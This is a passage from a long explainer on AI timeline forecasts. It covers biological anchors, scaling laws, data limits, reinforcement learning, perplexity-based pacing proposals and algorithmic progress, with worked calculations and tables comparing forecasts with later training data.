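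However, the calculation covers only the animals' brains. A developer repeating evolution would also have to simulate their surroundings, which Cotra expected to take little computation. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects much higher estimates. Simulating the whole Earth raises the total to 10⁴⁵ FLOP by a method based on thermodynamics, and to 10⁶⁰ FLOP if the simulation includes every molecule. Another objection is that intelligent observers exist only where evolution produced them, so the evolution of intelligence on Earth may have been unusually lucky. Accounting for this could raise the estimate by up to another factor of a million. The anchor is therefore a less secure upper limit than its size suggests.

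Cotra combined the hypotheses by giving each a probability of being the cheapest one that works:

| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime, adjusted | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
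| None of these is enough | More | 10% |

### From a requirement to a date

To turn these requirements into a date, Cotra needed to know how much compute a developer could buy each year. She assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's yearly output. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and she expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years, so a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025. That makes the largest run of 2025

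$10⁹ × 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is close to the forecast made five years earlier.

Better algorithms would also halve the requirement every two to three years. If it halves every 2.5 years, a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 achieves as much as 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP would have with 2020 methods. After that, spending, prices and algorithms together multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year. The medium-horizon requirement is almost 20 million times larger than the 2025 figure, and the gap closes in

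ln(1.9 × 10⁷) ÷ ln(2.46) ≈ 19 years

or in about 2044. Cotra's own model gives later dates because growth in it gradually levels off, and because it uses a wide range of values for each requirement. Epoch AI, in a guide to the report, lists the results as an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. AI had progressed surprisingly fast, and she thought short-horizon training might be enough. She had also adopted a less demanding definition of "transformative", which accounts for part of the ten-year change.

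Most of Ajeya Cotra's draft report is about how much computation training requires, and most of the argument over the report was about that too. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that her estimates of this requirement span more than 20 orders of magnitude, while she spent relatively little time on prices, budgets and algorithms. Those inputs turned out to matter more. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander compares them with later data, using a 2025 review by John Crox. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. Cotra's settings imply slower growth after 2025, at 2.5-fold, but measured growth was 10.7-fold. The largest error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra had put at about 1.3-fold a year and Epoch AI measured at threefold.

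The table shows how much this changes the dates. Both columns start in mid-2025 and assume constant growth. The first column uses Cotra's forecast for that year's largest run and her growth rates. The second uses Grok 4's compute, five years of threefold algorithmic progress, and 10.7-fold growth.

| Anchor | Year reached at Cotra's rates | Year reached at measured rates |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime, adjusted | 2027 | 2024 |
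| Neural network, short horizon | 2035 | 2027 |
| Genome | 2041 | 2029 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 2044 | 2030 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 2053 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2060 | 2037 |

Developers may not be able to sustain the measured rates into the 2030s, and Cotra's limit on spending would delay the last two dates in her column. Still, faster growth makes the medium-horizon date 14 years earlier. At the measured rates, switching from a short horizon to a long one delays the date by only seven years, although the long-horizon requirement is ten million times larger.

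Crox got a similar answer by putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's 2023 model, which moved its median date for human-level AI from 2043 to 2030. Alexander notes that this matches current opinion, but that is only agreement between forecasts that have not yet been tested.

A few early critics had seen the weakness. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the whole model depended on Moore's law continuing, and remarked in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress came from a single paper about image classifiers. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn objected that Cotra used single values for the rates of progress instead of ranges. This made the model overconfident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

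### After training runs passed a lifetime

Google's PaLM used two and a half times the unadjusted lifetime figure for its training compute in 2022. GPT-4 used about 21 times the lifetime figure in 2023, and Grok 4 used about 500 times. None of these models could do everything an educated adult can.

This holds even for high estimates of the brain's computing power. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of the range Carlsmith finds plausible, a lifetime comes to 10²⁶ FLOP, and training Grok 4 took five times as much. The brain would have to perform more than about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for a lifetime's computation to exceed the largest training run Epoch AI listed in July 2026.

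Networks trained with current methods need more computation than a growing brain does. If the estimate for the brain is right, people learn what they know with 10²⁴ FLOP, so that amount could be enough in principle. People may need less because they inherit a great deal from evolution, in which case developers have to use computation to reproduce some of evolution's work, at least once. Or people may learn more from each experience, in which case there is a better learning algorithm to find, and whoever finds it could train a human-level system on hardware that many companies already own.

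Cotra's adjusted figure has held up better. She predicted that the unadjusted lifetime figure would be too low, and later models support her reasons. Assuming algorithms become three times as efficient each year, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms, ten times the adjusted median. This does not refute the estimate, which has a long upper tail. By early 2026, according to Alexander, the best models could do many tasks that take people hours and were close to managing a full day's work. Such early progress would be surprising if AI became useful only at 10³⁴ FLOP. In hindsight, a 5% weight for the lifetime anchor looks too low.

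This progress does not rule out the short-horizon anchor. Alexander argues that it does, because models can already do tasks lasting seconds and are not yet transformative, but the anchor concerns the length of the experience a model needs in training, not the length of the tasks it can do. The hypothesis is that a model can learn long tasks mostly from short ones, given about 10³¹ FLOP, and no model has been trained with that much, even after counting better algorithms. If anything, the hypothesis has gained support, because language models get much of their ability from predicting the next token and can now work for hours.

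### Can biology set a limit for machines?

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in an essay called *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He mainly objected that brains and computer programs use computation so differently that we can't use the amount one needs to estimate the amount the other needs. Similarly, a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would use that figure to predict when human-level AI will arrive.

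He also expected the first human-level AI to use some undiscovered method. Assuming that the requirement halves every few years cannot represent such a discovery. Alexander, whose review *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work* covers the dispute, later compared such a discovery to building an aeroplane. That was impossible in 1900 and practical by 1920, but not because an existing machine had steadily become cheaper.

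Yudkowsky's third complaint was that a report written in 2020 had arrived at 2050, which matched the writer Charles Platt's joke that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away. In an imaginary dialogue quoted on the wiki page *Bio Anchors*, Yudkowsky has Open Philanthropy reply that the same method would have pointed to around 2050 in earlier years too. If so, this is a reasonable defence, because a forecast that was always thirty years away would have given earlier dates in those years, though 2050 could still be wrong.

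In December 2021, Holden Karnofsky replied directly to Yudkowsky in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Karnofsky helped to run Open Philanthropy, so he was defending work that his own organisation had commissioned. On his blog, Cold Takes, he had called Cotra's method the most informative forecast he knew of for transformative AI. In the reply he explained why, though he accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard. He used the method to find limits on the date of transformative AI.

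This defence assumes that training one enormous model is an unusually crude way to build AI. If it would work by some date, cleverer methods can only make AI arrive sooner. Yudkowsky's unknown method would be one of them, so his objection does not undermine that date as a limit on how late AI could arrive. The limit is useful only if the large requirements are sufficient, and nobody can yet check Cotra's 80% confidence that the long-horizon amount or less would be enough. The defence also does not justify using 2050 as a best guess. Cotra did give 2050 as her median, and Yudkowsky's criticism of that use of the report was fair.

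By Alexander's account, no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky described had appeared by early 2026, and progress had come from more compute and a steady stream of improvements, as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky still seems likely to be right that the date will be earlier than 2050. He argued that this would hold with or without a new paradigm, since either existing methods would pay off quickly or researchers would look for better ones.

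### Ranking brains and networks together

Jacob Cannell put forward a more optimistic comparison in 2022. He multiplied the computation a system does per step by the number of steps it learns for, and argued that the result predicts how capable the system is, whether it is an animal or a neural network. He listed 17 examples to support this, including:

| System | Computation while learning |
|---|---|
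| *C. elegans* (nematode worm) | 10¹¹ |
| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet (classifies photographs) | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| VPT (plays the video game Minecraft) | 5 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Language areas of the human brain | 10²⁴ |
| Whole human brain | 10²⁵ |

Cannell saw no sign of a special design in the human brain. It has the same main parts as other primate brains but is larger and spends longer learning, and language lets each person learn from earlier generations. He therefore expected networks to become as capable as people once many research teams could afford the same amount of computation. He forecast this for 2026 to 2032 and gave a 75% chance that human-level AI would arrive by 2032.

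The order of the animals is hard to dispute, but it supports many theories, because animals with large brains also tend to live long and differ from worms in other ways. Comparing animals with neural networks takes more judgement. A program that plays Minecraft and a raven have almost no tasks in common, so placing them side by side depends on what one finds impressive. Cannell also listed the computers that secured the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which performed 5 × 10²⁸ operations and had no intelligence. He meant his rule to apply only to efficient learning systems, so its predictions depend on knowing how efficient a system is.

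GPT-4 passed Cannell's figure for the human brain's computation in 2023, and Grok 4 used 50 times that much, so matching the brain's computation did not produce human-level ability. Cannell had partly allowed for this, since he thought human-level AI might also need new algorithms. His forecast date was much earlier than Cotra's because he assumed that networks learn about as efficiently as brains, whereas she started by assuming that they are a thousand times worse. The training record is closer to her assumption, but she also assumed slow algorithmic progress, which cancelled out that advantage.

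### From one threshold to a sliding scale

Cotra and Cannell both looked for an amount of compute at which human-level AI becomes possible. Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025) replaces this single threshold with a gradual relationship, in which AI can do a larger share of the tasks in the economy as effective training compute grows. The compute available for running models then determines how much work AI does on those tasks. Epoch AI says Moravec's 1976 essay and Cotra's report inspired this link between compute and ability.

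Users can change the amount of compute at which the model assumes AI can do every task. They can enter a huge number if they believe in the evolution anchor, or a small one if they believe in the lifetime anchor, and compare the effects on wages, investment and output, but the model does not show which anchor is right.

A gradual relationship between compute and automation also changes how budgets grow. Cotra set a path for spending in advance. In *GATE*, automating some tasks raises economic output, and part of the increase pays for more chips and research, which allow more tasks to be automated. A high requirement for full automation is therefore less of an obstacle if the first tasks are valuable and take little compute to automate. The model can optionally have investors start out unsure of the requirement and revise their beliefs as they see how much automation each increase in compute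 brings. Uncertain investors may spend less at first, which slows automation and economic growth.

*GATE* has some of the same gaps as the forecasts it builds on. It treats better algorithms as a simple multiplier on compute, though an improvement may help large models more than small ones. It also leaves out the supply and quality of data, so a developer's simulated progress doesn't slow when useful training text runs out.

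## What scaling laws say about how far more computation goes

Nobody has trained a human-level system, so the biological anchors can only suggest how much training one would need. Scaling laws are based on completed training runs. Researchers train many models, record each one's loss, and fit a formula that relates loss to model size, data and training compute. They can then use the formula to predict the loss of a larger run.

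Loss is a model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, and the model's loss is the average over all the tokens it predicts in the text. A model that typically gives the right token a probability of 14% has a loss of about 1.97. Researchers also call this measure log-perplexity.

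### The laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. As long as nothing else held the model back, each doubling of the number of parameters lowered the loss by about 5%, and each doubling of the data by about 6%. With the best choice of model size, the loss L depended on training compute C as

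L ∝ C^(−0.050)

so ten times as much compute lowered the loss by about 11%. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude without a visible bend. The design of the network mattered surprisingly little. Changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect.

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. With a tenfold budget, the model should be about 5.5 times as large and the training data only 1.8 times as large. They favored size, even though doubling the data lowers the loss slightly more than doubling the size does, because a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Developers mostly followed the advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion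 tokens.

The advice was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with up to 16 billion parameters and up to 500 billion tokens. They fixed the model's size and varied the length of training, then fixed the compute and varied the size, and then fitted a formula to all the results. All three methods suggested that size and data should grow in roughly equal proportion, so ten times as much compute should go with about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens.

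To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, it answered 67.5% correctly, over seven percentage points more than Gopher. It also needed only about a quarter as much compute to run.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Developers usually lower it gradually, and a model does best if the rate reaches its minimum just as training ends. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, so when they measured a model partway through, its rate was still too high. Short runs therefore looked worse than they should have, which favoured small models trained for longer at low compute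 budgets. As a result, the best model size seemed to rise faster with compute than it does.

### The formula and its values

The Chinchilla formula is

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss that comes from having too small a model, and the third is the loss that comes from too little training data. Together these two terms are the reducible loss.

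| Value | Hoffmann and colleagues | Corrected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| a | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| b | 0.28 | 0.366 |

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) derived the corrected values from 240 of the original results, reconstructed from the colours of dots in a published chart. The original values implied that the best ratio was about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had only 20. Hoffmann's team had stopped its fitting program before it found the best values, and rounding made the fit worse. The corrected values give a best ratio of about 20, which agrees with the other two methods.

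The rule for dividing compute follows from the formula. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed budget can have a larger model only by using less data. The loss is lowest when 1% more parameters would help exactly as much as 1% more data. Because a and b are almost equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the budget, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows. At 20 tokens per parameter,

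C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP therefore suits a model with about 69 billion parameters trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens, almost exactly matching Chinchilla.

### What a lower loss costs

With the corrected values, Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.157, of which 0.081 comes from its limited size and 0.075 from its limited data. Gopher's is 0.182, with 0.050 from size and 0.132 from data. Gopher's loss is higher because it was trained on too little data for its size.

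If a developer always divides compute in the best way, the reducible loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.178), where 0.178 is ab/(a + b). Halving it therefore takes

2^(1/0.178) ≈ 49 times as much compute

This would lower Chinchilla's total loss from about 1.97 to 1.90. The probability that the model typically gives to the right token would rise from 14% to 15%, compared with 16% for a perfect predictor.

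The table shows how long such improvements take at two growth rates given earlier, fivefold a year for training compute and 1.49-fold for compute per dollar.

| Cut in reducible loss | Compute needed | Time at 5× a year | Time at 1.49× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 times | 4 months | 1.5 years |
| 50% | 49 times | 2.4 years | 9.7 years |
| 90% | 400,000 times | 8 years | 32 years |

Steady progress in loss thus depends on compute multiplying every year. A developer that instead added the same amount each year, equal to the compute it started with, would halve its reducible loss after 48 years and halve it again after almost 2,400. A slowdown in spending would therefore soon affect progress from added compute, though better algorithms could still lower the loss without more compute.

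Many developers choose not to follow the Chinchilla rule because it minimises training compute and ignores the compute needed to run the model. Qwen3-8B, the small model used as an example throughout, had about 4,500 training tokens per parameter. The formula implies that a model with 38 billion parameters could have reached the same loss with a tenth of the training compute, but would need almost five times as much compute to run. These figures are rough because the formula comes from models with far fewer tokens per parameter, but they show that developers can use more compute in training to reduce the compute needed to run a model.

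### The supply of text

More compute cannot make up for missing data indefinitely. In the formula, making a model infinitely large removes the second term but leaves the third. Trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, such a model would still have almost half of Chinchilla's reducible loss.

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that people have produced about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a model on 300 trillion tokens once would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 54 times as much as Grok 4 took. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest run will reach that size around the beginning of 2028. Developers who train small models on very large amounts of text would run out of text sooner.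 Qwen3-8B was already trained on 36 trillion tokens, although these may not all have been public text written by people.

Developers can also repeat text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that four passes over the same text are nearly as good as the same amount of new text, but that further repetition soon stops helping. Four times as many tokens suit a model four times as large, and training that model would take 16 times as much compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, the text supply would last another 1.7 years.

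Better data selection also helps. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with data and methods from different years between 2019 and 2025. The newer data reduced the compute needed to reach the same test results by a factor of 12, and the newer models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the effect at full scale could be quite different.

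A shortage of text looks likely to make scaling harder in the late 2020s, but not to stop it. Even with a single pass over 300 trillion tokens, the lowest possible reducible loss under the formula is 0.011, one-fifteenth of Chinchilla's. The bigger problem may be that some skills are barely recorded in writing. Scientists publish the experiments that worked but rarely explain how they chose them, and another trillion tokens of ordinary web text would not supply those explanations.

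### The direct approach

These scaling laws do not show how low the loss must go before a model can do a person's job. *The Direct Approach* (2023), by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu for Epoch AI, proposes a way to find out. If nobody can tell a model's writing from a skilled person's over the length of a scientific paper, the model can presumably write papers as well as that person does. They therefore asked how much compute it takes to train a model that passes this test.

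Reducible loss provides the link, because it measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge who is trying to tell the model from a human writer. The evidence adds up from one token to the next. A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure needs odds of 9 to 1, or ln(9) ≈ 2.2 units of evidence. The number of tokens the judge must read is about

2.2 ÷ reducible loss

which for Chinchilla is 14 tokens. Human judges notice less than an ideal one, so Barnett and Besiroglu included a factor for how many more tokens they need. For a paper of 10,000 tokens, the corrected Chinchilla values give these requirements:

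| Tokens a human judge needs, compared with an ideal judge | Reducible loss needed | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| The same number | 0.0002 | 6 × 10³⁹ |
| 10 times as many | 0.002 | 10³⁴ |
| 100 times as many | 0.02 | 4 × 10²⁸ |

The method is meant to give an upper bound, because a model might do the work without imitating people perfectly, and another kind of training might need less compute. The estimates range from about 70 times Grok 4's training compute to a figure close to Cotra's evolution anchor. Each tenfold change in the judge's skill changes the estimate by a factor of 400,000, so the bound is useful only if that skill is known accurately.

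The unavoidable loss, E, is an even bigger problem. Nobody can measure it directly, and Besiroglu's estimate of 1.82 has a standard error of 0.03, which is larger than the reducible loss in the table's easiest case. The original and corrected values of E differ by 0.12, six times that reducible loss.

The bound also holds only if the training data contain enough examples of people doing the task. Researchers measure loss on text that people wrote, but a working model has to continue its own text, so an early mistake can lead to others. Given this uncertainty, the direct approach is better evidence that some finite amount of training would be enough than of how much is needed.

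### Loss and ability

Models can become useful long before their writing is indistinguishable from a person's. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models that differed in size and amount of training. Models with the same loss did about equally well on tests, whether they had reached that loss through size or data. On some tests, every model scored no better than chance until its loss fell below a certain level, after which scores rose.

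What models can do may therefore change abruptly even while their loss falls smoothly. Developers can forecast their next model's loss quite well, but they can't use the scaling law to predict when the next abrupt change will come. When OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

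Those figures also show that the link Du and colleagues found no longer holds once developers add other kinds of training. The table gives loss figures from OpenAI and from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The ability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The companies measure loss on different texts and in different units, so losses are comparable only between models from the same company.

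| Model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 and still scores 12 points lower.

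### Practice and thinking time

The difference between GPT-4o and o3 comes mostly from two newer ways of using compute. The first is reinforcement learning. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, developers give it large numbers of maths problems and programming tasks. A program checks each answer, and training makes successful approaches more likely. The second is letting the finished model write out long chains of reasoning before it answers, which uses more compute per question. OpenAI's o1, first released in September 2024, combined the two.

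Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. But the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that this progress would be hard to sustain. In OpenAI's charts of o1's results on a school mathematics competition, using 100 times as much reasoning raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, it would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much reasoning.

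Reinforcement learning is inefficient because it provides so little information, which is also the problem with Cotra's long horizons. A model can learn from every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and then find out only whether the final answer was right. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning provides between a thousand and a million times less information than pretraining for the same compute.

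The first increases in reinforcement learning were affordable because it began as a tiny part of the training budget. For Grok 4, xAI used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would multiply the whole training budget by 5.5. Ord calculated that an improvement as large as that between two GPT generations would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. Longer reasoning has a different drawback because the user pays for it with every question.

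There are good replies to parts of this argument. A score that cannot exceed 100% has to level off, so a curve from one test is weak evidence about the gains on harder tasks. A model may also learn more useful things from right and wrong answers than from most next-token predictions. The method can improve too. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Devvrit Khatri and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of it using over 400,000 hours of chip time. Scores followed predictable S-shaped curves, but some versions levelled off at a higher score than others. These results support Ord's view that each method runs into diminishing returns, but they also show that his figures for o1 need not apply to later methods.

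A rough comparison of OpenAI's models also shows substantial returns to compute. OpenAI said it trained o3 with about ten times as much compute as o1 and let it reason for longer, and o3's ability score was 6.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 reportedly had about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4 and scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, whose loss was close to GPT-4's. Pretraining looks somewhat better per tenfold increase, but o1's reinforcement learning probably took far less compute than GPT-4's pretraining, so multiplying it by ten took much less additional compute.

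Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides the broadest measurement, covering 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models that predict text equally well, ability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year. About half of the progress, with a range from 35% to 75%, therefore came from something other than better text prediction. That half includes gains from better methods and training examples as well as more compute, so it doesn't directly measure the return on reinforcement learning. It shows that progress after pretraining continued well into 2026.

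Longer reasoning has diminishing returns too. In December 2024, an early version of o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. That roughly halved the errors, but few users would pay 172 times as much for it. The return also depends on the model. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, that some models make much better use of extra tokens than others.

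### The return of pretraining

While reinforcement learning attracted most of the attention, OpenAI's models improved slowly at predicting text. Mowshowitz points out that their loss hardly changed from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-5.2 almost three years later, apart from GPT-4.5. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

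The scaling law may still hold, because it describes how loss changes with compute and data for a given method, and OpenAI published only how loss changed over time. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong gives an ordinary explanation: OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems, applied the research it had accumulated in that time, and used chips it already had for larger runs. If that is right, part of the recent speed comes from catching up and will not last.

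Ord suspected that the sudden change might come from how OpenAI measured loss. OpenAI used its own code as the test text, and newer models train on more code. Ivanov tested the downloadable models on code, web text and other material and got similar results with each. This makes Ord's explanation less likely but does not rule it out for OpenAI's models.

Improvements in ability did not accelerate as much as improvements in loss. According to 机器之心, METR saw no comparable acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The industry as a whole may not even have sped up twice. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts, Nostalgebraist argued in 2026 that OpenAI's scores had begun to rise about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Both companies may have had the same acceleration from large-scale reinforcement learning, at different times. Such an acceleration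 could fade once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the budget, as Ord expects.

### What perplexity measures

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. He published the loss figures to support a proposal that AI companies agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and not pass them until people can understand and monitor the models well enough. Perplexity is a single number that covers a wide range of abilities and, unlike a test with a top score of 100%, remains informative as models get better. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

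Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, which teaches them to solve science problems and write code. His main examples are the OpenAI and Claude models in the table above. A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 is more capable.

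Kaplan, quoted in Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". This means that a developer can predict roughly how much a larger pretraining run will improve the pretrained model, but not everything the model will be able to do after later training.

Kaplan's other objections are to basing a rule on loss. Developers could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be as capable as any other. A limit on pretraining would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. And nobody knows the lowest possible loss, which is the same uncertainty about E that undermines the direct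 approach. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) report in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki himself raised this problem.

Training compute has become an even worse guide to ability than loss. Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable models of their time, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a fifth of Grok 4's total. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), but a commenter there points out that the largest models may have used more, since Anthropic said only "most". The figure excludes experiments and the production of training data, for which Anthropic still needs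 a great deal of compute.

### Is scaling reaching its limits?

The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic fit Raschka's conclusion that pretraining has not levelled off better than they fit the claim that scaling is reaching limits. That claim appears in the November 2026 report of AI100, a long-term study of AI based at Stanford University, and there is a good case for it. Halving the reducible loss takes 49 times as much compute, public text may run short within a few years, and reinforcement learning is no longer a small part of the compute budget. But the scaling laws have predicted since 2020 that further progress would take steep increases in compute. A limit in the stronger sense would mean that the loss had stopped falling or that a lower loss had stopped helping, and the two companies' figures show neither.

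The abilities of current systems are also very uneven. An AI proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In the same month, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck to their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

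The contrast makes sense if progress depends on feedback as well as compute. A computer can check a mathematical proof, so a model can make millions of attempts and learn which ones succeed. No existing program reliably checks whether a research report emphasises the right result, and an experienced person may need hours to judge one. More compute allows more attempts at both tasks, but it increases the amount of reliable feedback mainly in mathematics. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since proofs and research reports differ in many other ways.

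Epoch's test also shows that models with similar general ability scores can perform very differently at a particular job. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same on Epoch's index, but on Epoch's own work Astra averaged 65% and Fable 82%. A forecaster could not have told from the models' loss, training compute and index scores which was closer to doing an Epoch researcher's job.

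## How better algorithms lower the computation needed

Better algorithms helped Anthropic train most of its 2026 Claude models with less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing how much compute was needed in different years to reach the same result, such as a certain loss or test score. If a 2020 method takes 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some loss and a 2023 method takes 10²³, algorithms became ten times as efficient in three years.

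### A chess champion on a 1994 desktop

Chess is a good first example because game results measure a program's strength and the speeds of old computers are well known. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Michael Hippke tested how slow a computer could be and still play as well as Kasparov, the champion whom Deep Blue beat in 1997. He used Stockfish 8, a strong program that searches through sequences of moves, and simulated 10,000 matches against older programs and slowed-down copies of Stockfish. He imitated slower machines by limiting how many positions the program could examine, then used old speed tests to convert those limits into MIPS.

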